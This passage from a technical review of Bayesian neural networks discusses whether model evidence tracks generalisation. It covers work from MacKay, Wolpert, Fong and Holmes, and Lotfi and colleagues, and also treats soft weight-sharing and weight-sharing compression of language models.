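The evidence agreed less well with test error, as many networks with low evidence had a low test error. Each network had a single decay constant for all its weights, and MacKay blamed this for the mismatch. A network may need large weights in one layer and small ones in another, but a single constant gives both layers the same prior width, which cannot suit both. This lowers the network's evidence for a reason that has little to do with its predictions.

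He repeated the experiment with the three constants that became his standard model. The evidence rose greatly and tracked the test error much better. A perfect match is not expected, because 200 test pairs give only a noisy estimate of a network's true error. Even for a network that computed the exact relation, the mean squared test error would vary by about 7% from one test set to another.

In *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*, Wolpert quoted MacKay's description of the first result as "a failure of Bayesian prediction" and his view that such a failure is an opportunity to learn. Wolpert objected that MacKay had changed the model while looking at the test set, until the correlation he wanted appeared on that same set. He argued that MacKay should have used a separate validation set to make the change, but that anyone who trusts a validation set that far could use it to set $\alpha$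 and $\beta$ directly, without the evidence. He also criticised MacKay's earlier curve-fitting test, in which the evidence selected $\alpha=2.5$, because the test error hardly changed over three orders of magnitude around that value, so almost any method would have passed.

MacKay answered that the failure had exposed a bad assumption. The case against a single constant does not depend on the test set, since a prior whose meaning depends on the units of the inputs is wrong for any data. The evidence, which is computed from the training pairs alone, also rose. But the improved correlation is weaker support than it looks, because a poor correlation had prompted the change. A fairer test would use new data and a prior chosen beforehand.

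### Fat in minced pork

Hans Henrik Thodberg of the Danish Meat Research Institute came close to such a test in 1993. Thodberg's *Bayesian Backprop in Action* used networks to estimate the fat content of minced pork from the near-infrared light that passes through it. A spectrometer measured absorption at 100 wavelengths, and Thodberg reduced these measurements to their first ten principal components, the combinations along which the samples vary most. The networks had one to eight hidden units and direct connections from input to output. They had three decay constants from the start, grouped slightly differently from MacKay's.

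Networks with high evidence again had low test errors. Thodberg formed a committee from the 12 networks with three hidden units whose log evidence was above −270, and averaged their predictions. In principle each member should count in proportion to its evidence, but Thodberg weighted them equally because the Gaussian approximation made the log evidence too uncertain for small differences to matter. If a committee contains $N_c$ truly different solutions, its log evidence is the members' average plus $\log N_c$, or 2.5 for 12 networks, because the posterior then occupies $N_c$ times the volume.

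The committee's error was 6% lower than its members' average and 21% lower than that of a conventional network trained with early stopping. Averaging the predictions of members that disagree always gives a lower root-mean-square error than the average of the members' errors, so the 6% reduction does not show that the evidence chose good members. The 21% reduction is more informative, but it combines the effects of the decay constants, the selection of members and the averaging.

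Thodberg also used the evidence to decide whether to prune, that is, to remove connections from a trained network. Choosing which connections to keep uses up information in the data, so it needs its own Occam factor. If a fraction $\phi$ of $m$ possible connections remains, its logarithm is

$$m\big[\phi\log\phi+(1-\phi)\log(1-\phi)\big].$$

A network with ten inputs and six hidden units has 60 connections between them. Removing half of these carries a penalty of 41.6 in log evidence, which gains elsewhere must offset for pruning to raise the evidence. On the meat data, pruning the networks with six hidden units slightly lowered the evidence and slightly increased the test error. On artificial data from a sparsely connected network, the pruned networks had higher evidence, as expected.

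### When no setting of the weights is right

The networks in both studies could represent the true relation fairly well. In *Hyperparameters, Evidence and Generalisation for an Unrealisable Rule* (1994), Glenn Marion and David Saad, physicists at the University of Edinburgh, studied a model that could not. Their model is linear, meaning that its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The rule that generates the data combines two linear rules, one more common for inputs near the origin and the other for inputs further out. The combined rule is nonlinear, so no choice of weights reproduces it.

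Marion and Saad calculated the average evidence and the average error on new inputs, in the limit where the numbers of inputs and examples are both very large. They compared the hyperparameters that maximise the evidence with those that minimise the error. The two choices coincide when the rule is linear. They also coincide when the rule combines two parts that draw their inputs from the same distribution, because the mismatch then acts like extra noise. When the rule is nonlinear, maximising the evidence no longer gives the lowest error.

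Even for fairly large departures from linearity, though, the error was only a few percent above the best possible, and this excess shrank further when real noise was much larger than the nonlinearity. Marion and Saad concluded that the procedure might still be a reasonable way to set hyperparameters, but that improving the model would be better. They also found that in the linear case, if one hyperparameter is fixed at a bad value, maximising the evidence over the other can lead away from the lowest error. Their analysis covers the choice of hyperparameters for one model, not the choice between networks, where much more can go wrong.

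### Early predictions count as much as late ones

The rules of probability allow us to write the evidence as a product of predictions. In logarithms,

$$\log P(D)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P(t_n\mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1}),$$

where the inputs are left out of the notation. Each term is the log probability that the model gives to the next target after learning from the previous ones. The last terms come from a model that has seen nearly all the data, so they are a good guide to its performance on new examples. The first term comes from the prior alone, and it counts just as much.

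For example, suppose we measure an unknown constant ten times, with noise of standard deviation 1. The true value is 1, and we get five 0s and five 2s, so the average measurement is also 1. The "zero model" assumes that the constant is exactly 0. The "free model" has one weight, the constant itself, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The table gives log probabilities, with the first two rows averaged over all orders of the measurements.

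| | Zero model | Free model |
|---|---|---|
| First target | −1.92 | −5.52 |
| The other nine together | −17.27 | −14.42 |
| Log evidence (sum) | −19.19 | −19.95 |
| Expected score on a new target | −1.92 | −1.42 |

The zero model has 2.1 times the evidence of the free model, but it predicts worse. Its mean squared error on new targets is 2, while the free model's is 1, which comes from the noise alone. The free model has lower evidence because it spreads its first prediction over a range of several hundred, so any particular value is improbable. One measurement corrects this, and the free model predicts better from then on. With twelve measurements, half of them 0 and half 2, the free model would have the higher evidence too.

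Widening the free model's prior to a standard deviation of 1,000 would raise the zero model's evidence advantage from a factor of 2.1 to 21, but would hardly change the free model's predictions after ten measurements. Averaging the two models instead of choosing one gives only slightly better predictions than the zero model. With equal prior probabilities for the two models and the free model's original prior, the zero model gets 68% of the weight, and the averaged prediction is 0.32.

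In a larger example, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, using smaller coefficients at higher frequencies. They compared a model that had all nine frequencies with one that had only the lowest three. Both had a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 on every coefficient. The nine-frequency model fitted the true function much better, but its log evidence was 28.9, against 53.8 for the three-frequency model. It predicted better after about 50 points, but its poorer predictions of the early points kept its evidence lower until there were 297 points.

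When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model a prior that shrinks with frequency, matching how they had generated the data, its evidence rose above the other model's. After 50 data points, its predictions were almost the same as with the old prior. This supports MacKay's view that low evidence for a good predictor points to a bad prior, but it also shows that improving the prior can greatly raise the evidence without improving predictions.

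### Cross-validation at every size

Cross-validation trains a model on part of the data, scores it on the rest, and averages over different ways of dividing them. It looks like a rival to the evidence, but Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the evidence is itself a form of cross-validation. The order of the targets makes no difference to the total in the one-step formula, so we can average every term over all orders. The term for the tenth target then becomes the average score on a random target after training on nine random others. Let $S(p)$ be the average log probability of a held-out target when $p$ targets are held out and the model learns from the other $N-p$. Then

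$$\log P(D)=\sum_{p=1}^{N}S(p).$$

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses only $S(1)$, and tenfold cross-validation estimates $S(p)$ with $p$ equal to a tenth of the data. The evidence combines the scores for every size of training set, including the empty one, and requires a single integral instead of $2^N-1$ test sets. Fong and Holmes also showed that, among scores added up step by step in this way, only the log probability gives the same total for every order of the data.

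A tenth of the terms in the formula come from badly trained models, whose predictions are made with less than 5% of the data on average. If the user will train on all the data, those terms measure performance in a situation that will never arise.

Fong and Holmes tested the effect on 100 points scattered around a straight line, with noise of variance 1. They compared a constant, a line and a parabola, keeping the prior on the constant term fixed and varying the prior variance of the other coefficients.

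| Prior variance | Log evidence, constant | Log evidence, line | Log evidence, parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 |
| 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |

With the widest prior, the constant model has the highest evidence, although the data came from a linear model. Fong and Holmes suggest training the model on some of the data before scoring begins. When a tenth of the data was used this way, the linear model had the best score under all three priors, and its score (rescaled to the full data set) changed only from −150.39 to −150.91.

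Ordinary cross-validation avoids the early terms altogether, but the evidence still has advantages. Researchers can use its gradient to adjust many hyperparameters in a single training run. Immer and colleagues also used it to detect symmetries in the data. Lotfi and colleagues criticise the evidence, but they report that maximising it works much better than cross-validation for Gaussian processes, where the evidence has an exact formula.

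### Tests on deep networks

Lotfi and colleagues then repeated MacKay's comparison with modern networks. They trained 25 convolutional and residual networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They followed the set-up of Immer and colleagues, computed the evidence with a Laplace approximation, and compared the networks' ranking by evidence with their ranking by test accuracy.

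The correlation between evidence and accuracy depended on the prior precision $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 100, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 they tended to be less accurate, and at 0.001 this negative correlation was stronger. The accuracies hardly depended on $\alpha$. But a small $\alpha$ means a wide prior, which lowers the evidence most for networks with many weights, and here the larger networks were often more accurate.

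Choosing $\alpha$ by maximising the evidence made the correlation positive again. A separate precision for each layer worked better than one for the whole network, as MacKay had found thirty years earlier with his three constants. With a single optimised precision, the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks alone. Lotfi and colleagues objected that nobody can tell in advance how many precisions are enough to make the evidence a reliable guide.

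These results count against the evidence as people compute it for deep networks, and less clearly against the exact evidence. The Laplace approximation describes only a single peak, and Lotfi and colleagues show what it misses with an example that has one weight $w$ and data whose mean is $\sin w$. Widening the prior takes in more peaks that fit the data equally well, so the exact evidence stays about level, but the Laplace estimate keeps falling because it counts only one peak. Something similar could explain part of the negative correlation at low $\alpha$. It can't explain the wave example or the Fong and Holmes table, because the evidence there is exact.

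Researchers still use the evidence despite the criticism. Pal and Rai describe the approximate evidence as a common way to choose the prior precision. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026), a theoretical study of models that fit their training data exactly, uses the evidence both to select the most plausible model and to weight models in an average.

### Leaving out the early predictions

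The remedy that Lotfi and colleagues propose is the conditional marginal likelihood. It drops the first $m-1$ terms of the sum:

$$\log P(t_m,\dots,t_N\mid t_1,\dots,t_{m-1})=\sum_{n=m}^{N}\log P(t_n\mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1}).$$

This is the evidence for the later data, using the posterior from the earlier data as the prior. It has nearly the same form as Fong and Holmes's score after preparation, and James Berger and Luis Pericchi introduced a related quantity in 1996. For the ten measurements, dropping just the first term puts the free model ahead by 2.85. In the wave example, after 85 of the 100 points, the nine-frequency model scores 28.9 and the three-frequency model scores 11.45.

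The conditional version is also easier to estimate by sampling. Weights drawn from the prior of a large network almost never fit the data, so averaging the likelihood over them gives a useless estimate. By contrast, weights drawn from the posterior given the earlier data usually fit the later data reasonably well.

On the 25 networks, the conditional score had a positive correlation with test accuracy at every prior precision. The largest convolutional networks did not fit the pattern because they were accurate but overconfident, and a few confident mistakes greatly lower a log probability. After Lotfi and colleagues rescaled the networks' outputs to correct the overconfidence, the correlation improved. They also used the conditional score to train the hyperparameters of Gaussian processes whose inputs first pass through a neural network. This worked better than training with the ordinary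 evidence when data were scarce, and the gap closed as the data increased.

This raises Wolpert's question again, because a score on held-out data is close to ordinary validation. The conditional score uses the joint probability of the held-out targets, so the model learns from each target before predicting the next, whereas validation scores each target separately with the same trained model.

Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, argues that this difference can make the conditional score fail too. A model may predict badly because its prior conflicts with the data, which matters less as data accumulate, or because none of its weight settings is right, which more data cannot fix. If the model with the better prior is also the one further from the truth, it predicts better at first but worse once there is enough data. The conditional score averages performance over part of this progression,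 so it can still favour the model that was better at first. Kirsch demonstrates the failure on a simple task with binary targets. The scores agree with unlimited data, but Kirsch warns that the "low" amounts of data at which they can disagree may still be large.

*Automated Model Discovery via Multi-modal & Multi-step Pipeline* (2025) instead adds a separate criterion to the evidence. Its program searches for models of a data set and approximates their evidence from only the best fit and the number of parameters. Because high evidence may not carry over to regions without data, the program also shows plots of each model to a vision-language model, an AI system that takes images and text, which rates how well the curve fits and how plausibly it continues beyond the data. On this view, the extra information has to come from outside the training data, as would a good prior.

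### What the evidence can guarantee

A branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives upper limits on the error on new data. Its limits combine the average training error of networks drawn from a posterior with a penalty for how far that posterior has moved from the prior. The log evidence has a similar form:

$$\log P(D)=\big\langle\log P(D\mid w)\big\rangle-\mathrm{KL}.$$

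The brackets denote an average over the posterior, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, which is zero if they are equal. For the free model, the two parts are −14.69 and 5.26.

Pascal Germain and colleagues turned this resemblance into a theorem in 2016. As Lotfi and colleagues state it, suppose that $-\log P(t\mid x,w)$ always lies between $a$ and $b$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training data, the expected value of $-\log P(t\mid x,w)$ on a new example, for weights drawn from the posterior, is at most

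$$a+\frac{b-a}{1-e^{a-b}}\Big[1-e^{a}\big(P(D)\,\delta\big)^{1/N}\Big].$$

Higher evidence gives a lower limit. For example, $a=0$ and $b=4.6$ suit a two-class classifier that never gives either class a probability below 1%. With $N=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 0.46 if the log evidence is −100 and 0.85 if it is −200. The second limit is worse than the 0.69 achieved by giving both classes a probability of one half. High evidence therefore guarantees good predictions here, but low evidence doesn't imply bad ones, so the results for the free model and the nine-frequency model are consistent with the limit.

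The guarantee has two other restrictions. It concerns a single network drawn at random from the posterior, whereas Bayesian predictions average over many networks, and the average can be much better if the networks disagree. It also applies only to a model chosen before seeing the data. Choosing the best of $k$ models means replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/k$, which for 100 models raises the limit in the example only from 0.46 to 0.47. But a program that adjusts a prior continuously is choosing among infinitely many models, so the argument gives no guarantee.

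Lotfi and colleagues show that searching for a model with high evidence can lead to overfitting. They used a small neural network as the prior mean of a Gaussian process and trained the network by maximising the evidence. The mean followed the training points closely, but the predictions elsewhere were poor and overconfident. MacKay's advice to look for new models when evidence and test error disagree carries the same risk if the search is wide enough.

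In the talk *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference*, Fortuin (2026) compares three measures of simplicity and finds that each needs a reference point: the evidence needs a prior, data compression needs a code, and PAC-Bayes bounds need a starting distribution. None of the three gives a neutral comparison between different network architectures, or between networks and Gaussian processes.

The evidence does better at a related task, comparing data sets for one architecture. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested measures meant to predict how well a deep network generalises. Many of these measures use the trained weights, and their values often changed wildly after small adjustments to training. For a 50-layer residual network trained on pictures of clothing, a tenfold change in the learning rate reversed the direction in which one popular measure moved as the proportion of false labels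 grew, but barely affected the test error. A PAC-Bayes bound based on weights was steadier, but gave almost the same value for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty.

Zhang and Louis had more success with a PAC-Bayes bound based on the evidence, which here is the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. It ranked the three data sets correctly by difficulty, tracked how quickly the error on each falls with more data, and rose steadily with the proportion of false labels. They computed the bound by treating the network as a Gaussian process, without training it. The bound therefore cannot reflect the choice of optimiser or how training changes the features the network extracts from its inputs.

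## What does soft weight-sharing add to weight decay?

So far the prior on the weights has been a Gaussian with its peak at zero, and only its width has been learned from the data. Nowlan and Hinton (1992), in *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, learn its shape as well. Their prior has several peaks, and during training each peak moves toward the weights near it and pulls them into a cluster. In their two small experiments, this worked best when a good solution used the same few weight values many times. Most later work uses the idea for compression, because a network whose weights take only a few values needs little storage.

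### What a single Gaussian gets wrong

Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero with a force proportional to its size, so the pull on a weight of 3 is thirty times the pull on a weight of 0.1. Weights that the network doesn't need shrink away, because shrinking them hardly raises the training error. But a large weight that the network does need also ends up smaller than the value that best fits the data. Using a separate decay constant for each layer helps only partly, since useful and useless weights in the same layer still share a constant.

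One remedy is a prior that mixes a narrow Gaussian with a broad one, both with mean zero:

$$p(w)=\pi_n\,\mathcal N(w;0,\sigma_n^2)+\pi_b\,\mathcal N(w;0,\sigma_b^2).$$

Here $\mathcal N(w;\mu,\sigma^2)$ is the Gaussian density with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the proportions $\pi_n$ and $\pi_b$ add up to one. Suppose the widths are 0.1 and 2 and the proportions are equal. A weight of 0.1 almost certainly belongs to the narrow Gaussian, and the pull on it is 9.2. A weight of 2 can only belong to the broad one, and the pull on it is 0.5. Small weights therefore shrink to almost zero, while large ones stay close to the values that best fit the data.

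Weigend, Huberman and Rumelhart had used a similar penalty, called "weight elimination", in 1990. It adds a term for each weight proportional to $w^2/(w_0^2+w^2)$, which is nearly quadratic for weights well below the constant $w_0$ and levels off for weights well above it. Nowlan and Hinton pointed out that this is very close to the mixture prior when the broad Gaussian is broad enough to be flat.

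Neither penalty can favour weights that are equal but not zero. Yann LeCun and others had already improved networks greatly by forcing chosen groups of weights to be equal. A convolutional network does this by applying the same small set of weights at every position in an image. But the designer has to know which weights to tie together, and Hinton (2013) remarked in *The Origin of Variational Bayes* that for most tasks nobody knows this in advance.

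### Learning the clusters along with the weights

Soft weight-sharing uses a mixture of several Gaussians and learns the mean $\mu_j$, width $\sigma_j$ and proportion $\pi_j$ of each. In the notation used for weight decay, the cost is

$$C=\beta E_D(w)-\sum_i\log\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathcal N(w_i;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2).$$

The first term is the training error and the second is minus the log prior. If the program also learns $\beta$, the cost must include the noise normaliser $-\tfrac N2\log\beta$. Otherwise the program could set $\beta$ to zero, and the data would have no effect on the fit.

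The responsibility of component $j$ for a weight is the probability that the weight came from that component:

$$r_j(w)=\frac{\pi_j\,\mathcal N(w;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)}{\sum_l\pi_l\,\mathcal N(w;\mu_l,\sigma_l^2)}.$$

The slope of the cost with respect to a weight is then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w_i}=\beta\frac{\partial E_D}{\partial w_i}+\sum_j r_j(w_i)\,\frac{w_i-\mu_j}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

Each component pulls the weight towards its own mean. The pull is stronger for narrower components and proportional to the component's responsibility for the weight.

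Suppose a weight is at 0.6 and the prior has two equally common components at 0 and 1, each with width 0.2. The component densities at 0.6 are in the ratio $e^{-4.5}$ to $e^{-2}$, so the responsibilities are 0.08 and 0.92. The component at 0 pulls the weight down with a force of $0.08\times0.6/0.04$, about 1.1, and the component at 1 pulls it up with a force of $0.92\times0.4/0.04$, about 9.2. The net pull is 8.1 towards 1, whereas weight decay with a prior of the same width would pull the weight towards 0 with a force of 15. The two components' pulls cancel at 0.5, and below that the weight moves towards 0 unless the training error pushes it back.

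The components also move. For given weights, the best mean for a component is the average of the weights, with each counted in proportion to the component's responsibility for it, and the best width is their spread around that mean. As a cluster tightens, its component narrows and pulls the weights harder, which tightens the cluster further. Nowlan and Hinton started with wide components, so that at first hardly any weight belonged firmly to one cluster and the task could influence the grouping. They adjusted the weights and mixture parameters together using conjugate gradients, a standard minimisation method.

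### Detecting a shift

Their conference paper, *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, reports both experiments. In the first, a network received a random string of ten bits and the same string shifted one place to the left or right, with the end bit wrapping round. Its task was to identify the direction of the shift. Nowlan and Hinton chose this problem because a good solution makes the same comparison at each position, so its weights repeat.

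The network had 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and 101 weights. Of 2,400 randomly generated cases, 100 were used for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,300 for testing. Each method started from the same ten sets of random weights.

| Method | Training cases correct | Test cases correct (± one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Back-propagation alone | 100% | 67.3 ± 5.7% |
| Early stopping on validation data | 98.8% | 83.5 ± 5.1% |
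| Weight elimination | 100% | 89.8 ± 3.0% |
| Soft weight-sharing, 5 components | 100% | 95.6 ± 2.7% |
| Soft weight-sharing, 10 components | 100% | 97.1 ± 2.1% |

Guessing would score 50%. Early stopping did worse than soft weight-sharing even though it used a validation set ten times the size of the training set. Weight elimination also needed validation data, to set the strength of its penalty. Only 2,048 different cases exist, so about 5% of the test cases would also have been in the training set by chance, but this raised every method's score alike.

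The learned prior explains the ranking. In a typical run with ten components, five formed distinct peaks, three became very broad, and the proportions of the other two fell to zero. None of the important peaks was at zero, so the assumption behind weight elimination, that many weights are unnecessary, was false here.

### Predicting sunspots

The second task was to predict the average number of sunspots in a year from the averages for the previous twelve years. Nowlan and Hinton copied the network of Weigend and colleagues, which had eight hidden units. They trained it on the years 1700 to 1920 and tested it on 1921 to 1955. They measured error by the relative variance, which is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the series, so always predicting the mean would score about 1.

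Soft weight-sharing scored 0.072 with eight components and 0.077 with three, averaged over ten runs. Weight elimination scored 0.086, a network of a different type 0.092, and the statisticians' preferred model, which switches between two linear formulas, 0.097. These last three figures came from single runs, though the one for weight elimination was the best that Weigend and colleagues had obtained. The standard deviation across the ten eight-component runs was only 0.0022, but this measures the effect of the starting weights, not of which years were tested. With 35 test years, a mean squared error is uncertain by roughly a quarter. The comparison is more reliable than that figure suggests because all the methods predicted the same years, but the 16% difference between eight-component soft weight-sharing and weight elimination is still modest evidence.

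This time the learned prior looked much like one narrow and one broad Gaussian, both centred near zero. The method had therefore learned something close to weight elimination, which fits the smaller gain. Hinton later reported that soft weight-sharing also gave the lowest errors when the network predicted many years ahead using its own predictions as inputs.

Neither experiment included plain weight decay. A small re-implementation, cybertronai's *Sunspots time-series prediction with soft weight-sharing*, does compare the two methods, using 16 hidden units, a simpler optimiser and a recalibrated sunspot series. Over five runs, the mean squared error was 0.00420 for soft weight-sharing, 0.00422 for weight decay and 0.00432 with no penalty. The first two are indistinguishable. Even the unpenalised network hardly overfitted, so there was little for either penalty to improve. Soft weight-sharing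 did cluster the weights, as it is designed to. Of the 208 weights from the inputs and biases to the hidden units, about 100 gathered at zero and about 50 near 0.27.

### A learned prior and a single set of weights

Hinton calls soft weight-sharing "empirical Bayes" because it learns the prior from the data. But it keeps only one setting of the weights rather than averaging over a posterior, so it gives no error bars for uncertainty in the weights and no Occam factor for comparing networks.

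Soft weight-sharing minimises over the weights and the parameters of the prior together, unlike MacKay's procedure. With a single Gaussian component centred at zero, it gives the same weights as the MAP method, which shrank the estimates almost to zero in the eight-widget example.

The danger is greater when the means can move. If one component's mean lies exactly on a weight and the component then narrows, the density at that weight grows without limit, while the other components still cover the rest of the weights. Each tenfold narrowing lowers the loss by 2.3 and leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The loss therefore has no lowest value, and a program that minimised it perfectly would end with a useless prior. In practice, training has to settle at a good local minimum or stop before a component collapses.

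Nowlan and Hinton guarded against this by optimising $\log\sigma_j$ instead of $\sigma_j$, which keeps the widths positive and stops them from shrinking too fast. They also wrote the proportions as a softmax, which keeps them positive and makes them sum to one. These measures slow a collapse but do not rule it out. A prior on the widths, such as a gamma distribution on each precision $1/\sigma_j^2$, is a firmer safeguard because its penalty eventually grows in proportion to the precision, while the gain from narrowing grows only logarithmically. The re-implementation forbids widths below 0.02.

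A component that narrows too early can also lose weights to another component. If the component at 1 in the earlier example shrinks to a width of 0.1 while the one at 0 keeps its width of 0.2, the responsibilities for the weight at 0.6 become 0.94 for the component at 0 and 0.06 for the component at 1. The net pull is now about 12 towards 0, so the weight joins the cluster at 0 instead of the one at 1.

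Another way to avoid the problem is to fix the prior before training. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) went back to a mixture of one broad and one narrow Gaussian, both centred at zero, and used the same widths for all the weights, partly to avoid fitting the prior to the training data. This prior can penalize large weights less heavily than weight decay does, but it cannot adapt to groups of weights that share similar values.

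### From better predictions to smaller networks

A prior also determines how many bits it takes to store the weights. If a sender and a receiver agree on the prior, an efficient code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a value of probability $p$. The second term of the soft weight-sharing objective is therefore the length of a message describing the weights, apart from a constant set by the rounding. The first term is likewise the length of a message that corrects the network's errors. Minimising their sum applies the minimum description length principle, the principle of choosing the model that gives the shortest total message.

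The saving in storage can be large. Suppose 95% of a network's weights are zero and the rest are spread evenly over 15 other values. An ideal code needs an average of 0.48 bits per weight, whereas ordinary storage uses 32 bits, about 66 times as many.

In *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression*, Ullrich, Meeds and Welling (2017) achieved savings of this size on small networks. They started from a trained network and spread 16 components evenly across the range of its weights. They fixed a 17th component at zero with a proportion of 0.999, to express a strong prior belief that most weights are unnecessary. After retraining, they merged nearly identical components and set each weight to the mean of the component most responsible for it. In one network, only about six of the 17 components remained important.

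The method compressed a fully connected network for handwritten digits by a factor of 64, and the error rose from 1.89% to 1.94%. It compressed a convolutional network for the same task by a factor of 162, and the error rose from 0.88% to 0.97%. The best earlier results in the comparison were 56 for the first network and 108 for the second. The method also compressed a residual network with 2.7 million weights by a factor of 45, but the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.48% to 8.50%. On VGG, an image network with 138 million weights, it was too slow to give usable results.

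Ullrich and colleagues saw components collapse in their first experiment, after which weights could no longer leave their clusters. They suggested a gamma prior on the precisions as a remedy. They also multiplied the log prior by 0.005 during training, which makes the prior much weaker than Bayes' rule requires. The resulting method is useful for compression, but its weights are not the MAP estimate for the mixture it learns.

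*Soft Quantization* (Bernstein, Di Carlo and Schwab, 2026) replaces the mixture with a constant attractive force between any two weights in the same layer that are closer than a set distance. Clusters form within the first few passes through the data, and nobody has to choose how many there are. The whole network uses the same two constants, for the strength and range of the attraction.

On a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, Bernstein and colleagues' method gave higher accuracy with fewer bits per weight, across a range of settings, than a standard 4-bit method that rounds the trained network's weights. They describe the rounding method as a reasonable first approach, not the state of the art. Their method also retrained the network for 30 passes through the data, whereas the rounding method involved no retraining.

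### Language models and their outliers

The weights of language models are harder to cluster because a few of them are very large. Rounding the weights is the usual way to compress these models, and *LegoLM* (2026) reports that nobody had systematically studied weight sharing across a whole language model. It found that typical weight sizes vary up to threefold between layers, and that a short list of shared values cannot represent the extreme weights well.

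Weights are easier to share within a single matrix. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the 58.7 million weights of one matrix with 32 shared values, which reduced storage by a factor of two to four. It ran K-means, which assigns each weight to the nearest cluster centre, after training, so the clusters could not influence what the network learned.

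*SQS* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the Bayesian idea. Each weight has some probability of being zero and otherwise comes from a mixture of Gaussians. Its method learns these probabilities by variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, and predicts by averaging over four random draws of the compressed weights. To handle outliers, it divides each layer's weights into four ranges, two of them for extreme values, and fits a separate mixture to each.

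They tested it on two small language models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion), by measuring how well the compressed models judged whether a film review was positive or negative. The comparison included DGMS, an earlier mixture method, and AWQ, which rounds every weight to 4 bits. The published compression rates leave out the record of which weights are zero, so the last column adds one bit per weight for methods that need that record.

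| Model | Method | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Published compression | With the record of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | AWQ | 0.46 | 8× | 8× |
| Llama 3.2 | DGMS | 46.67 | 7× | 5× |
| Llama 3.2 | SQS | 1.48 | 21× | 13× |
| Qwen 2.5 | AWQ | 1.54 | 8× | 8× |
| Qwen 2.5 | DGMS | 50.80 | 16× | 11× |
| Qwen 2.5 | SQS | 2.46 | 11× | 8× |

DGMS reduced the accuracy of both models to chance or below, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its failure to represent the large weights. Treating the outliers separately also matters for their own method, SQS. On Qwen, using four ranges of equal size instead more than doubled its loss of accuracy, to 5.40 points. With the zeros counted, SQS still compresses Llama more than AWQ does but loses more accuracy, while on Qwen it reaches the same compression as AWQ and loses more accuracy.

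In a separate test, Wang and colleagues compared priors directly by compressing an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-100 with two versions of their method. One used a plain Gaussian prior, and the other used a prior that gives each weight a nonzero probability of being exactly zero. When half the weights had to be zero, the loss was 4.51 points with the Gaussian prior and 3.12 with the other. When four fifths had to be zero, the losses were 44.04 and 5.59 points. A single Gaussian is therefore a poor prior for heavy pruning, even though weight decay also pushes weights towards zero.

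### Can a mixture prior find simple solutions?

Compression starts from a network that already works, but Nowlan and Hinton had also hoped that a preference for simple weights would lead training to solutions that generalise. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) returned to this hope in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, using transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They proved that, with suitable mixture priors, a large enough transformer can encode the data in a message at most a constant longer than one based on the best computer program for the data. So in principle, a mixture prior can reward any regularity that a program can express.

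They tested the objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The test strings were longer than the training strings, so a network could succeed only by learning the general rule. All three networks classified every training string correctly.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the weights | Correct on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
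| Random | Training error only | – | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% |

The hand-built solution scores far better on the objective, with a description more than 3,000 times shorter. But training from random weights never came close to it, and the resulting network was little better than chance on longer strings. To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a much smaller network to copy its input. The hand-built solution to that task had a prior with several narrow peaks. When training started from random weights, the learned mixture instead merged into a single peak, the kind of prior that weight decay assumes.

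## What does a prior over weights say about functions?

Weight decay and soft weight-sharing both encode assumptions about weights, but people use a network for the function it computes. Every prior over weights implies a prior over functions, because each draw of the weights gives a function. Wolpert pointed out in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights* (1993) that training with weight decay looks for the most probable weights, which may not give the most probable function.

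### From the density of weights to the density of functions

Take a network with one weight $w$, a standard normal prior, and output $o=\tanh w$ for its only input. The most probable weight is 0, which gives an output of 0. But a short interval of weights of width $dw$ maps to an interval of outputs of width $(1-\tanh^2w)\,dw$, and both intervals have the same probability. The density of the output is therefore

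$$p(o)=\frac{p(w)}{1-\tanh^2w}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-w^2/2}\cosh^2w.$$

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $w=2\tanh w$. The solutions are 0 and ±1.915. The density has its peaks at outputs of ±0.96, where it is 0.77, and a dip at 0, where it is 0.40. The tanh function squeezes large weights into a short range of outputs, so even a modest probability gives a high density there:

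| Weights | Probability | Outputs | Average density of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.383 | −0.462 to 0.462 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.061 | 0.905 to 0.987 | 0.74 |

Wolpert extended this to whole networks. Measuring devices and computers have finite precision, so a network has a finite number of possible inputs, and a function is a list $\phi$ of its outputs for all of them. Suppose this list has exactly as many numbers as the network has weights. A small box around $w$ then maps to a small region of functions whose volume is larger by the factor

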